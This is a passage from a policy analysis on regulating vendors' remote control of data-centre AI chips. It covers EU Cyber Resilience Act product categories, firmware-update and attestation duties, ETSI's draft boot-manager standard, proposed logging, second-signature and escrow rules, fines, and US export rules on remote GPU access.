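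A product's category depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features without which it would not serve its purpose. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a summary of guidance that the Commission approved in July 2026, adds that each product has only one core functionality, which its technical documentation identifies. The manufacturer writes that documentation, so it makes the first decision about the product's category, but regulators can also look at the manufacturer's advertising, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

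The categories appear in the annexes to European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025). None of them mentions GPUs. These come closest:

| Category | What a GPU like the H100 has | What it seems to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor with security functions (class I) | Low-level firmware, stored keys, a protected mode for customers' data | "Central processing functions", which usually belong to the server's main processor |
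| Application-specific chip with security functions (class I) | The same features, plus circuits made for AI arithmetic | One specific function, since it also runs many other programs |
| Boot manager (class I) | Firmware that starts the hardware | A separate product whose main job is starting a system |
| Tamper-resistant microprocessor (class II) | Some protection for its keys | Central processing functions, and a design rated on a standard scale of resistance to attack |
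| Hardware device with a security box (critical) | Cryptographic functions | A tamper-proof enclosure around several components |

The first two entries require security functions that protect something beyond the chip. Confidential computing probably meets this requirement, because it protects customers' models and data and encrypts the connection to the main processor. Checking the GPU's own firmware is probably not enough. Nvidia could not avoid being covered by arguing that security is only a side feature of a GPU, since both entries treat the security functions as an addition to the processing.

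Coverage therefore depends on whether the GPU's processing fits an entry. The main processor runs the operating system and sends work to the GPU, so "central processing functions" is an odd description of what the GPU does. It is harder to say whether GPUs fit the entry for application-specific chips. An authority might decide that AI arithmetic is a specific function, but GPUs also simulate weather and render films.

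A data-centre GPU is probably an ordinary product, which Nvidia may assess without a notified body. Google's TPU, which does little besides AI, fits the application-specific entry much better. The two companies could therefore face different assessments for chips that do the same work.

Other parts of the same server are easier to classify. Network cards and managed switches are important products in class I. The Microchip controller that checks the firmware on some H100 boards probably is too, if Microchip sells it separately in the EU. An outside assessor might then examine the controller but not the GPU.

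The Commission can correct this without new legislation. Article 7 lets it add categories of important products, such as those that could disrupt or control many other products, normally with at least twelve months' notice. The new entry could read, "Data-centre accelerators: integrated circuits intended mainly for AI or other parallel computation in data centres, including their firmware." This would bring in outside assessors, but it would not settle who may control the chips.

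### Components inside other products

A GPU often reaches Europe inside a server that another company assembled in Asia. Nobody has placed that GPU on the EU market separately, so the server maker is the manufacturer of the whole product and must take care that its components are secure. Nvidia has no direct duty for the GPU, but it does have duties for the driver, which European customers download from Nvidia and which contains much of the GPU's firmware. Software supplied free of charge is still covered if supplying it is part of a business.

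The same approach affects the choice of assessment. Putting an important component into a product does not make the whole product important. For example, the European Commission says a news app with a built-in web browser does not have to undergo the assessment for browsers. This makes sense for news apps, and without it almost every phone would need an outside assessor, but it makes less sense for the security processor inside a GPU, because that processor controls what firmware the rest of the chip may run.

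A draft could close both gaps with two sentences: "The company that markets a chip under its name is the supplier of that chip, even if the chip enters the country inside another company's product. A component that decides which firmware a chip runs shall undergo the assessment for its own category, whether or not anyone sells it separately." One assessment of a design should count for every product that contains it, to limit the cost.

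### Services that control the product

Nvidia signs firmware, distributes updates and checks attestations on its own computers. Software that customers only reach over a network is usually a service and falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, unless it counts as "remote data processing". According to SCHUTZWERK, it does if the processing happens at a distance, the manufacturer is responsible for the software, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

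Nvidia's attestation service clearly meets the conditions on distance and responsibility. Whether the GPU needs the service is debatable, since the GPU still calculates without it and an owner can compare the values locally. But customers who require a passing attestation result cannot use Nvidia's confidential computing without a verifier. Under the guidance, a manual alternative also does not automatically take a remote function out of scope. The service is probably covered where customers depend on it for that result, but the drafting should remove the doubt.

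Lawyers and consultants already disagree about update servers. Orrick reads the July guidance as excluding a manufacturer's infrastructure for distributing security updates, along with its other internal systems. SCHUTZWERK treats an update service that the manufacturer runs as part of the product. Both may be right if they are describing different systems, such as a service the product needs in order to update and one that only stores files inside the company. The system that holds the signing key looks more like an internal one, in which case the Act doesn't cover the most powerful part of the update process.

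Trust Outpost, Nvidia's local store of reference values and revocation data, shows how arbitrary the boundary of what counts as a product can be. It is a product because the customer installs it, and the Commission's list of important products includes software that publishes the status of digital certificates. Nvidia's own servers do much the same job for far more customers, but Nvidia does not supply them as a product.

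A definition that covers these services wherever they run could read: "'Control service' means a service that signs or distributes firmware for a chip, decides whether the chip passes attestation, or issues or revokes a certificate or permission on which the chip's use depends." The law should put the duties on whoever provides the service. If it instead treated the service as part of the chip, Nvidia would be responsible for a verifier run by Intel or a government.

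### Chips that nobody sells

The Cyber Resilience Act applies when someone supplies a product for distribution or use in the course of business. A company that designs a chip, installs it in its own data centre and rents out computing time has supplied a service rather than a product. Google has used most of its TPUs this way, although it now sells some. A transfer of chips from Google to a European subsidiary might count as supplying a product, but lawyers could dispute this for years.

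The AI Act deals with the same problem better because it covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use. A chip law could adapt this: "'Supply' includes bringing a chip into use in the course of business, for the company's own purposes or to provide a service to others, even if nobody buys the chip."

The wording would not reach a chip that stays abroad and is used to serve local customers over the internet. Only a rule based on use, like the AI Act's, reaches such a chip.

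### Updates after the sale

EU law treats a product as new if someone substantially modifies it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Security fixes generally don't count. The size of the update doesn't matter, so even a small new feature might count if it opens a new connection or collects new data.

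An update that let Nvidia restrict a GPU could avoid counting as a substantial change in two ways. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a change is substantial if it alters the risk in a way the manufacturer had not already considered. A vendor that mentioned possible remote restrictions in its first risk assessment could argue that it had considered them. The restriction might also leave security intact, as when Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining slowed graphics cards without obviously making them less secure. A firmware update that slowed a data-centre GPU in this way might still count as substantial if it changed the GPU's intended purpose, but it would not change that purpose if the vendor had described it vaguely enough from the start.

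Older chips have even less protection. Orrick reports that a substantial modification to a pre-2027 product does not oblige anyone to bring the whole product into compliance.

The law should define a control change by what the change makes possible: "'Control change' means a change to a chip's firmware, settings or attestation rules, made after its first supply, that creates or extends a way to collect information from the chip, restrict it or disable it, whether or not the supplier planned the change." The definition includes attestation rules because changing them can make a verifier reject firmware that it used to accept. It would exclude an ordinary security fix but cover an urgent revocation of unsafe firmware, so the law should let the supplier carry out such a revocation immediately and explain it afterwards.

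### A definition based on control

These definitions fix gaps in laws whose scope depends on the product. A law could instead apply to anyone with the power to alter or disable another person's device remotely.

The obvious wording is "able to alter or disable a device remotely without the owner's consent". It would probably miss Nvidia, because the owner of a data-centre GPU has to install any new firmware. Nvidia's power lies in approving firmware and judging attestations. The definition has to name these powers:

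"A person has remote control of a device if, without physical access to it, that person can:

- alter, restrict or disable it, and the owner cannot prevent this while keeping the device in normal use
- decide which firmware it accepts, and the owner cannot replace that person's key
- cause it to fail a check on which its normal use depends."

Nvidia meets the condition on firmware for all its recent data-centre GPUs, and it meets the condition on checks wherever customers insist on attestation. A government that ran a compulsory location check would also have remote control, even if it had never made or sold a chip. The Fleet Intelligence agent would not count as remote control because it only reads data, so a law meant to cover monitoring too needs a separate provision.

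This wording keeps the sensible part of the argument in the Anthropic case, that power over a product after delivery is a risk. The wording applies to everyone who holds that power, so officials would have less room to single out a company they dislike.

### A hobbyist's board and an open-source project

Broad definitions can also catch people whom legislators did not have in mind. A hobbyist who designs a small computer board, sells 200 of them online and sends out firmware updates over Wi-Fi would be providing a control service, and adding a feature that reports the board's temperature would be a control change. If the sales amount to a business, the Cyber Resilience Act probably treats this person as a manufacturer already, and there is no good reason to add rules written for companies like Nvidia.

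Suppose that volunteers maintain open-source firmware for servers and publish each version on a website. They distribute firmware, so they also provide a control service. The Cyber Resilience Act treats free software as being on the market only if the supplier makes money from it, for example by charging for it or by using it to sell other services. Under the Act, contributors who do not control the releases have no duties, and a foundation that supports the project has only light ones.

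Any exemption for firmware should depend on who controls the signing key, whatever the licence. If all open-source firmware were exempt, Nvidia could publish its firmware under an open licence and keep the key. Anyone could then read and modify the code, but the GPU would not run the modified version without Nvidia's signature.

The control-based definition does this without a special exemption. It doesn't cover the volunteers, who can't alter anyone's server because the owner or the server maker decides whether to install their firmware and whose key to trust. It doesn't cover the hobbyist either if buyers can switch off the updates and load their own firmware, but it does if the board accepts only firmware signed by the hobbyist.

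| Definition | Data-centre GPU | Hobbyist's locked board | Open-source firmware project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control service | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Control change | Covered | Covered | Covered if it adds monitoring or limits |
| Supply, including own use | Covered | Covered if it is a business | Not covered, since it supplies no chips |
| Remote control | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

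A size limit would exempt the hobbyist who sells locked boards, and the export formula offers a convenient unit for setting it. If each board does 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, it scores 320 (40 × 8), and all 200 together score 64,000, about as much as four H100s. If a law applied only to those who control at least as much computing power as 1,000 H100s, the hobbyist would have to sell nearly 50,000 boards to be covered.

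A threshold on the total computing power that one person or company controls works better than a threshold for each chip. A designer cannot escape the law by making its chips slightly slower, and a hospital with only eight Nvidia GPUs is still protected, because Nvidia's total is far above the limit. But a total on its own would also cover every large phone maker, since millions of phones add up to a great deal of computing power. Phones may deserve similar rules, but those rules don't belong in a law on AI infrastructure.

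The provision that decides who has duties could therefore read: "This law applies to any person or public authority that, in the course of its business or functions, has remote control of data-centre chips in this country with a combined performance above the amount in the Schedule." The definitions of control service and control change would then apply only to those who hold such control, so the hobbyist and the volunteers would have no duties. "Data-centre chips" should include any chip that a data centre uses. Otherwise, a vendor could avoid the law by selling the same hardware as a gaming card.

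The regulator would need to review the limit in the Schedule every year or so, because as chips get faster, a fixed limit would gradually bring in universities and small companies that control only a few hundred of them.

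## Writing conformity requirements for chips and firmware updates

A law that covers whoever controls a chip must also set duties that an assessor can test. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a useful starting point because it already has detailed security requirements for firmware. These requirements are mostly sensible, but they are designed to keep attackers out and put few limits on what a vendor may do with its own signing key.

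### What the Act already requires

Makers must be able to fix security holes through updates. Where appropriate, products must install these updates automatically, though users can opt out or postpone them. The Act's preamble exempts components and equipment for professional networks from the automatic installation requirement, so the owner of a data-centre GPU will normally choose when to update. Makers must also supply security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome change in an urgent patch.

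According to Orrick's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, makers generally have to support a product for at least five years. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release. The ten-year rule helps an owner rebuild an old server, but it does not clearly oblige the vendor to keep an attestation service running for that long.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting and any severe security incident. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report 14 days after a fix becomes available, or within a month for an incident. A vendor would almost certainly have to report the theft of a firmware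 signing key, but probably not its own use of the key to slow down customers' chips.

The maker must also write technical documentation covering the product's design, risks and test results. Regulators can demand this documentation, but owners have no general right to see it. It may contain little about the signing key, because the maker probably keeps the key in internal systems that the Act does not cover.

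### Routes to compliance

The Act offers four ways to show that a product complies:

| Route | What happens | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control | The maker tests the product and declares that it complies | Makers of ordinary products, and of class I products that fully follow suitable standards |
| Type examination | A notified body examines the design and a sample, and the maker builds every unit to match | Any maker |
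| Full quality assurance | A notified body audits how the maker designs, tests and updates its products | Any maker |
| European certificate | An assessor tests the product under an EU cybersecurity scheme | Makers whose products a suitable scheme covers |

Makers of class I products can follow a harmonised standard instead of getting an outside assessment, because the standard turns the Act's general wording into specific tests. For example, the Act requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", which a notified body would have to interpret for itself, but a standard might require that the product refuse a file with an altered signature. This route is open only if the Official Journal cites the standard and the maker applies all of it. A notified body must still assess the product against any of the Act's requirements that the standard doesn't cover.

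This route saves scarce assessors for riskier products, and most makers of class I products will probably want to use it. The drawback is that the maker runs the tests and interprets the results, and no outsider sees them unless a regulator asks.

### The draft standard for boot managers

A boot manager is the firmware that starts a device and loads its operating system. ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards bodies, has drafted a standard for boot managers called EN 304 623 (ETSI, 2026). It is one of 17 drafts that ETSI sent to 41 member organisations in August, with final versions expected by December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This account follows the June draft, so a drafter should check it against the final text.

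Boot managers are class I products. The standard for them will cover the firmware that starts the server around a GPU, but perhaps not the GPU's own firmware, which Nvidia does not sell separately. It leaves read-only code inside chips to other standards. It also covers only the Act's requirements for the product itself, so a maker needs another standard, or a notified body, to cover how it handles vulnerabilities.

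The draft has three security levels, and the maker declares the one that matches its product's features. The lowest is for firmware that nobody can change after manufacture. The middle level requires signature checks, updates, logging and a way to install keys, and the highest adds hardware protection. At the upper two levels, the main rules are:

| Subject | What the draft requires | What it leaves to the vendor |
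|---|---|---|
| Signatures | The device checks start-up code and updates, and refuses anything that fails | What the firmware does, and which customers get it |
| Rollback | The device blocks unauthorised returns to older versions, and at the highest level protects the version counter in hardware or makes tampering evident | When to raise the minimum version |
| Keys | Trusted keys change only if somebody is physically at the device or supplies a validly signed file | Who holds the private key, and whether owners can install their own |

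The draft also sets out how to test each rule. To test the rule on keys, for example, the assessor tries to change a trusted key in four ways. The device must accept the change when the assessor is physically at the device or uses a file from a trusted signer, and refuse it when there is no authorisation or the file has a bad signature. A vendor's valid signature is therefore enough authorisation under this test, although a note suggests that makers of critical systems consider requiring two independent forms.

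The June draft added duties that come closer to addressing vendor control. Makers must document who decides which code the device may run, what outside services that decision depends on, and how the arrangement can change. They must also explain how others can check whether software is authorised. If the boot manager lets one party transfer the authority to decide which code runs, the transfer needs explicit approval. The maker can't include the transfer in an automatic update or make it a condition for the device to keep working. The May version, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for boot managers* (2026), had none of these duties in its section on access control. ETSI published both drafts, so outsiders can see the change, which they could not do with the confidential drafts on AI.

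These additions help an owner understand the vendor's power, but they don't reduce it. A vendor could still meet the requirements while stating that it alone will always decide what the device runs.

### A signature from the rightful owner of the key

Suppose a vendor signs new firmware that halves the speed of its GPUs in one country, and the draft applies to those GPUs. The update has a valid signature, an authorised source and a higher version number than the last one. If the documentation also states that the vendor controls the firmware, the update passes all of these checks.

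This is because the draft's security analysis assumes that the manufacturer operates its update system securely. Its list of supply-chain threats includes leaked keys, infected development tools and attacks on the update system, but not a vendor that misuses its own key. Security standards are normally written this way, since engineers have to trust something. It becomes a problem only when a legislature treats a passing result as evidence that nobody can misuse the chip.

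The Act may go further than the draft, because it requires products to protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". The draft's technical rules replace "user" with "authorised entity", which can include the manufacturer. ETSI made this change to avoid confusion between the Act's definition of a user and technical access roles, a distinction boot managers need. But the change also removes an owner's best textual argument against a vendor. A drafter could restore that argument by writing "not authorised by the owner or by this law".

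### Duties for the holder of the key

A legislature could add the following duties for anyone with remote control of data-centre chips. It should require an outside assessor to check compliance, because a GPU probably counts as an ordinary product and the vendor would otherwise assess itself.

| Duty | Possible wording | Evidence for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | "The supplier shall enter every signed release in a public log before any chip accepts it." | The chip refuses a correctly signed release that is missing from the log |
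| Notice | "The supplier shall describe each control change publicly, in plain language, at least 30 days before it takes effect." | Past notices match the changes in the source code |
| Second signature | "A chip shall accept a change that restricts or disables it only if the body named in the Schedule has also signed it." | The chip refuses a restriction signed by the supplier alone |
| Independent verifier | "The supplier shall give any qualified verifier the data needed to check a chip without contacting the supplier." | An outside verifier, cut off from the supplier, correctly judges good, outdated and altered firmware |
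| Continued operation | "A chip shall keep the functions it had at first supply if any service of the supplier ends." | A disconnected test server still works after the assessor moves its clock past every expiry date |
| Escrow | "The supplier shall deposit with an independent body everything a successor needs to maintain the firmware." | In a yearly drill, the body builds, signs and installs a working release |

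A log is useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite it. Web browsers already rely on suitable logs for website certificates. The log's operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one final hash covers the whole log. Changing an old entry would change the final hash. To prove that a release is among n entries, the vendor needs to supply only about

log₂ n hashes

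For 1,024 releases that is 10 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes, which can travel with the firmware.

Running the log costs little. It costs more to change a chip's start-up code so that it checks the log, and this is impossible where that code is read-only. For chips already in use, verifiers could instead reject any firmware that is not in the log. Apple designed a similar system for the servers that run its AI features, so that an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. A log would show that a secret release had been made for one country's chips, but not what the release does. The log's operator could also show different logs to different people, so outside bodies need to compare copies.

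Notices are also cheap to produce. They are likely to fail by being vague, as in "improves stability", and the assessor's comparison with the source code is meant to catch this. Vendors should publish notices openly instead of sending them to registered owners, because registration would tell vendors who has their chips. Cloud companies would have to pass notices on to their customers, whom a restriction may affect most.

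The second signature is the most powerful of these duties and the hardest to design. A chip can check who signed a file, but it can't determine whether the code restricts anything. If the vendor labels its own releases, it can label a restriction as a routine fix. It is safest for the second body to check the label on every release before signing it. For illustration, if a vendor issues 24 releases a year and each takes ten working days to check, the work would take 240 days, slightly more than one engineer's year. Large releases could take far longer. The body may also start approving releases without reading them, so the regulator should occasionally submit a disguised restriction as a test.

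Checking two signatures requires no unusual technology. ETSI's draft already requires many boot managers to support combined checks with more than one signing method, in case one method becomes unsafe. The rule covers how updates are signed and not who signs them, but a device that can check two signatures could probably be made to require them from two organisations.

Independent verifiers need the vendor's reference values, its revocation data and a description of the report format. Providing these costs the vendor little, although it may lose customers for its own service. The law should let the party that relies on the result, such as a hospital that rents GPUs, choose a verifier it trusts. If the party being checked could choose, a smuggler would pick a verifier that passes everything.

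For a chip to keep working after the vendor's service ends, its certificates must last as long as the hardware, or its owner must be able to renew them locally. This weakens security, because the chip misses later revocations and keeps working for anyone who steals it. Legislators who want a remote off-switch for smuggled chips therefore can't also promise that every chip will keep working without the vendor's service. They would have to write exceptions to that promise into the law for specific cases, such as a court order about a particular stolen chip.

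Escrow means leaving something valuable with a third party, which releases it only in agreed circumstances, such as the vendor becoming insolvent or refusing for more than 90 days to support a country's chips. Depositing the vendor's private signing key would be a mistake if the same key works on its chips worldwide, because a thief, or a government that seized the deposit, could then sign firmware for all of those chips.

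A safer deposit is a signed file that makes only the chips in one country accept a successor's key. The chips must support this handover, and many existing ones may not. The successor also needs the source code, the tools that turn it into firmware, and engineers who understand it, because the key only lets it sign firmware, not write it. The yearly drill is probably the largest cost, but without it nobody would know whether the deposit works. The vendor's government may also forbid it from depositing the code abroad.

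The log and verifier data requirements are the best ones to introduce first because they cost little, work partly on existing chips, and produce evidence that regulators need to enforce the other requirements. Escrow and the second signature suit new generations of chips better.

### When an update reopens the assessment

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, substantially modifying a product reopens its assessment. The law firm Linklaters reports that the Commission's March 2026 draft guidance called for judging case by case whether a modification is substantial. For software, the guidance suggested asking whether the update creates new ways to attack the product or materially changes existing ones. Whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. A company that took over firmware from escrow and added features for its customers could therefore acquire all of a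 manufacturer's duties.

The Act's test and the proposed test for a control change (new power to monitor, restrict or disable a chip) give different answers:

| Update | Substantial modification? | Control change? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs a memory fault | Generally not | No |
| Adds a network connection that reports the chip's location | Probably | Yes |
| Makes verifiers reject an unsafe older version | Probably not | Yes |
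| Deliberately slows one kind of calculation | Depends on the intended purpose | Yes |
| Gives another company the power to sign firmware | Probably not, if security is unchanged | No |

The last row shows a gap in the definition of a control change. The update transfers existing power over the chip to a different company, perhaps in a different country, but creates no new power. The definition should therefore also include a change "that alters who can exercise such control".

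If the maker used type examination, it must tell the notified body about any change that may affect compliance, and such a change needs additional approval. This gives outsiders more chance to examine updates but could delay their release. The maker and the notified body can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which kinds of security fix are routine.

### An urgent patch that slows some programs

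Security fixes sometimes make chips slower. Intel's 2023 fix for a processor flaw called Downfall could slow a few kinds of program by up to half, and Intel let operators switch it off. Urgent fixes can also cause new faults. In January 2018 Intel told customers to stop installing a fix for the Spectre flaw because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

Imagine that attackers are using a flaw in a data-centre GPU to read the data of other customers on the same machine. The vendor's patch closes the hole by disabling a memory shortcut. Most programs barely change, but medical imaging runs 20% slower. A hospital has eight of these GPUs and needs the equivalent of 6.8 at its busiest times. After the patch, its eight GPUs do the work of

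8 × 0.8 = 6.4

so scans start to queue. The hospital would need 6.8 / 0.8 = 8.5 GPUs, which means buying a ninth.

A patch that slows a GPU is probably not a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act if it makes the GPU safer and leaves its purpose unchanged. It may not be a control change either if the slowdown is only a side effect. But a vendor could disguise a deliberate restriction as a side effect of such a patch, so the law needs a measurable trigger, such as "any update that slows a program in the published test set by more than 5%".

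The review could come before or after the release. With a 30-day limit in both cases, the timetable would be:

| Day | Approval before release | Release first, then review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vendor learns of the attacks | Vendor learns of the attacks |
| 1 | Early warning due | Early warning due |
| 3 | Full notification due | Full notification due |
| 5 | Vendor submits the patch | Vendor releases and logs the patch, and explains the slowdown |
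| 19 | Customers are still waiting | Final report due |
| 35 | Regulator approves, and owners can start installing | Regulator accepts the slowdown or orders a narrower patch |
| 49 | Final report due | |
| 65 | | Narrower patch due, if ordered |

Let a be the daily harm from leaving the hole open, b the daily harm from an improper restriction, and p the chance that the patch contains one that the regulator would catch. Waiting T days for approval costs a × T. Releasing first has an expected cost of p × b × T. Approval before release is therefore better only if

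p × b > a

The length of the review cancels out. If one patch in 20 contained an improper restriction, that restriction would have to do more than 20 times as much daily harm as the attacks to justify delaying every patch for review. For an update that restricts chips and fixes nothing, a is zero, so waiting does not reduce security and approval should come before release.

The calculation assumes that owners install the patch immediately and that the regulator can undo the harm at the end of the review. It fails if the patch also blows a fuse that permanently blocks the older version, because the hospital could then never reinstall it. But without that block, an attacker could reinstall the older version and exploit its security hole. As a reasonable compromise, the vendor could postpone the permanent block until the review ends and, in the meantime, let only an authenticated owner reinstall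 the older version. This seems compatible with ETSI's draft, which defines rollback protection as preventing "unauthenticated installation" of older firmware.

The hospital may not need the protection that slows its GPUs. If it runs only its own programs on them, no other customer is there to steal its data. The law could require vendors to let owners switch off such a protection unless doing so would endanger someone else. A cloud company with many customers on one GPU would have to keep it on.

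The emergency clause could read: "A supplier may release a fix at once if attackers are exploiting the flaw or are likely to do so soon. The regulator shall decide within 30 days whether any loss of performance is necessary. Until then, the supplier shall not make the change irreversible." The law should also state that if the regulator misses its deadline, the fix stays in place but owners can switch off the slowdown where that is safe for others, so that neither the vendor nor the attackers gain from the delay.

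### What open designs can show

Much of this work would be easier if assessors could read the design of the part that checks signatures. OpenTitan, which Google started and the British non-profit lowRISC manages, is an open-source design for a separate security chip. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began producing the first commercial version in 2025. Caliptra is a block that designers build into a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU.

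Anyone can read these designs, look for hidden functions and run simulations. If the firmware build is reproducible, an assessor can also compile the published code and check whether the hash of the result matches that of the signed release. A match is strong evidence that the vendor has published the code the chip runs. Both projects also show that vendors need not have sole control. OpenTitan separates the chip maker's keys from the owner's and lets a new owner install its own keys. Caliptra can require the owner's signature on its firmware as well as the vendor's.

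An open design proves much less about a finished chip. The factory or the company that adapted the design may have changed it, by mistake or on purpose. The vendor also sets the fuses that decide which keys the chip trusts and whether test connections remain open. Caliptra is only a small part of a GPU, so the rest of the firmware can stay secret and still restrict the chip. Caliptra would correctly report the hash of that secret firmware even though nobody outside the company had read the code.

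Checking a finished chip against its design is possible but difficult. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy photographed the insides of four chips and compared the images with design files in which they had planted 40 differences. They found 37 and missed three, all on the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology from around 2011. Circuits on today's AI chips are far smaller. The examination also destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample.

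A regulator could still reward open designs by letting assessors reuse an earlier review of the same OpenTitan or Caliptra version and spend their time on the fuses, test connections and closed firmware. But the key holder's duties should apply in full, because an open chip accepts a harmful signed update just as a closed one does.

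## Enforcing the rules against suppliers abroad

A duty to log firmware releases changes what a vendor does only if refusing is worse for the vendor than complying. Nvidia keeps its signing keys and most of its engineers outside the countries that buy its chips, so a regulator in one of those countries has to work through what it can reach, such as importers, customers, unpaid invoices and access to the market.

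### Five tools

The Cyber Resilience Act gives most of the enforcement tools to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale.

Information requests are the mildest tool. A company risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for refusing to hand over its documentation, and up to 1% for giving misleading answers. A chip regulator should ask who can use the signing key, which restrictions the firmware can already apply, and how many chips are in use in the country. Refusing to answer is itself a breach, and it is far easier to prove than a hidden function in the firmware.

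The Act also puts duties on importers, who may bring in a product only if its maker has assessed it and prepared the documentation. An authority can therefore stop a shipment without dealing with the maker. But an importer can't change the firmware, and it may be small. An importer can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a reseller with a turnover of €50 million could be fined a fifth of its annual turnover for a fault in Nvidia's code, and Nvidia could then find another reseller.

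The Act allows makers to appoint a representative in the EU but doesn't require it. A chip law could require it: "A supplier without an establishment in this country shall appoint a representative here who has authority to answer the regulator and insurance sufficient to pay a fine."

Procurement conditions can go further than general law. A ministry can refuse to buy GPUs unless the contract includes escrow, long-lived certificates and damages if the vendor cuts off support. But a single ministry buys too little to have much influence over a large vendor. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue last quarter, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A government can get more influence by imposing the same conditions on every cloud company it rents from, since those companies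 are much larger customers.

Contracts will also have to cover risks that European certificates leave out. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that certification under the proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would use only technical criteria and would not test for protection against foreign laws. Under the proposal, operators that break the Commission's rules on suppliers could face fines of up to 7% of turnover. A hospital group that uses a chip could therefore face a higher percentage fine than the chip's maker would under the Cyber Resilience Act. The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as proposed, would instead regulate the most critical suppliers directly, placing the duty on the company that can carry it out.

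Exclusion from the market is the most severe tool. An authority can order a maker to correct a product, and it can also restrict the product's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Recalling GPUs from hospitals would do more harm than most of the faults it might fix, so a ban should normally cover new sales and still allow security updates. The threat of a narrow ban is also more credible. Nvidia has little reason to fear that a government will ban all its chips, but it might well expect a ban on a single model.

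### What a fine is worth

For breaches of its main requirements, the Cyber Resilience Act allows a fine of €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. If every quarter were the same, the ceiling would be:

$115.8 billion × 4 × 0.025 ≈ $11.6 billion

The law uses revenue from the previous financial year, so the actual ceiling depends on when the authority acts. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was about $57 billion, which would give a ceiling of only $5.7 billion. But the Act's main duties start in December 2027, and by then the annualised figure may be too low.

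Nvidia's net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is roughly $720 million a day, so the maximum fine is about 16 days' profit. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the record fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's turnover.

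A company can comply with a rule, refuse and risk the fine, or leave the market. If Nvidia thought it had a one in five chance of the maximum fine, refusing would cost it an expected $2.3 billion. A public log of firmware releases would cost a tiny fraction of that, so even an unlikely fine should be enough to make it comply. The same threat probably wouldn't be enough if Nvidia expected a dozen other countries to copy the duty, or if its own government opposed it.

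The cost of leaving depends on how much Nvidia sells in the market and whether it can sell the same chips elsewhere. Suppose the EU accounts for a share S of its revenue, and other buyers would take a share r of those chips at the same price. With Nvidia's annualised revenue of $463 billion and gross margin of 74.8%, leaving would cost it each year

S × $463 billion × 0.748 × (1 − r)

S is hard to find from sales records. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). A regulator should ask Nvidia where its customers use the chips. For illustration, let S be 10%, or $46.3 billion of sales a year. The buyers' loss below is the extra they would pay for substitutes that do the same work:

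| | Shortage of chips | Plenty of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Share Nvidia can sell elsewhere | 90% | 20% |
| Nvidia's yearly loss from leaving | $3.5 billion | $27.7 billion |
| Extra cost of substitutes | 30% | 10% |
| Buyers' yearly loss | $13.9 billion | $4.6 billion |

The percentages are guesses, but the reversal between the columns would remain under most reasonable alternatives. In a shortage, buyers lose more than Nvidia, and they lose still more if they have to wait a year or two for a substitute. Leaving would also cost Nvidia less than the maximum fine if it could resell at least about two-thirds of the chips. A heavy fine might then lead the company to leave the market instead of complying.

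The market in 2026 has looked much more like the first column. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, reported in March that demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre production was three times TSMC's capacity, and that all three big makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for the year. A government that wants a demanding rule may do better to pass it now and have it take effect when supply eases.

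### The United States reaches data centres through the chips

American law continues to apply to an advanced chip after its sale, and it also covers chips made abroad with American technology. Until recently it mainly controlled who received the chips, so Chinese companies could still rent computing time on them in places such as Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets two main licence requirements. The first applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a higher than normal risk of smuggling. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The second applies worldwide, when an exporter knows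 that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how this works. "Significant" means a combined performance score above 12 million. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is

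12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

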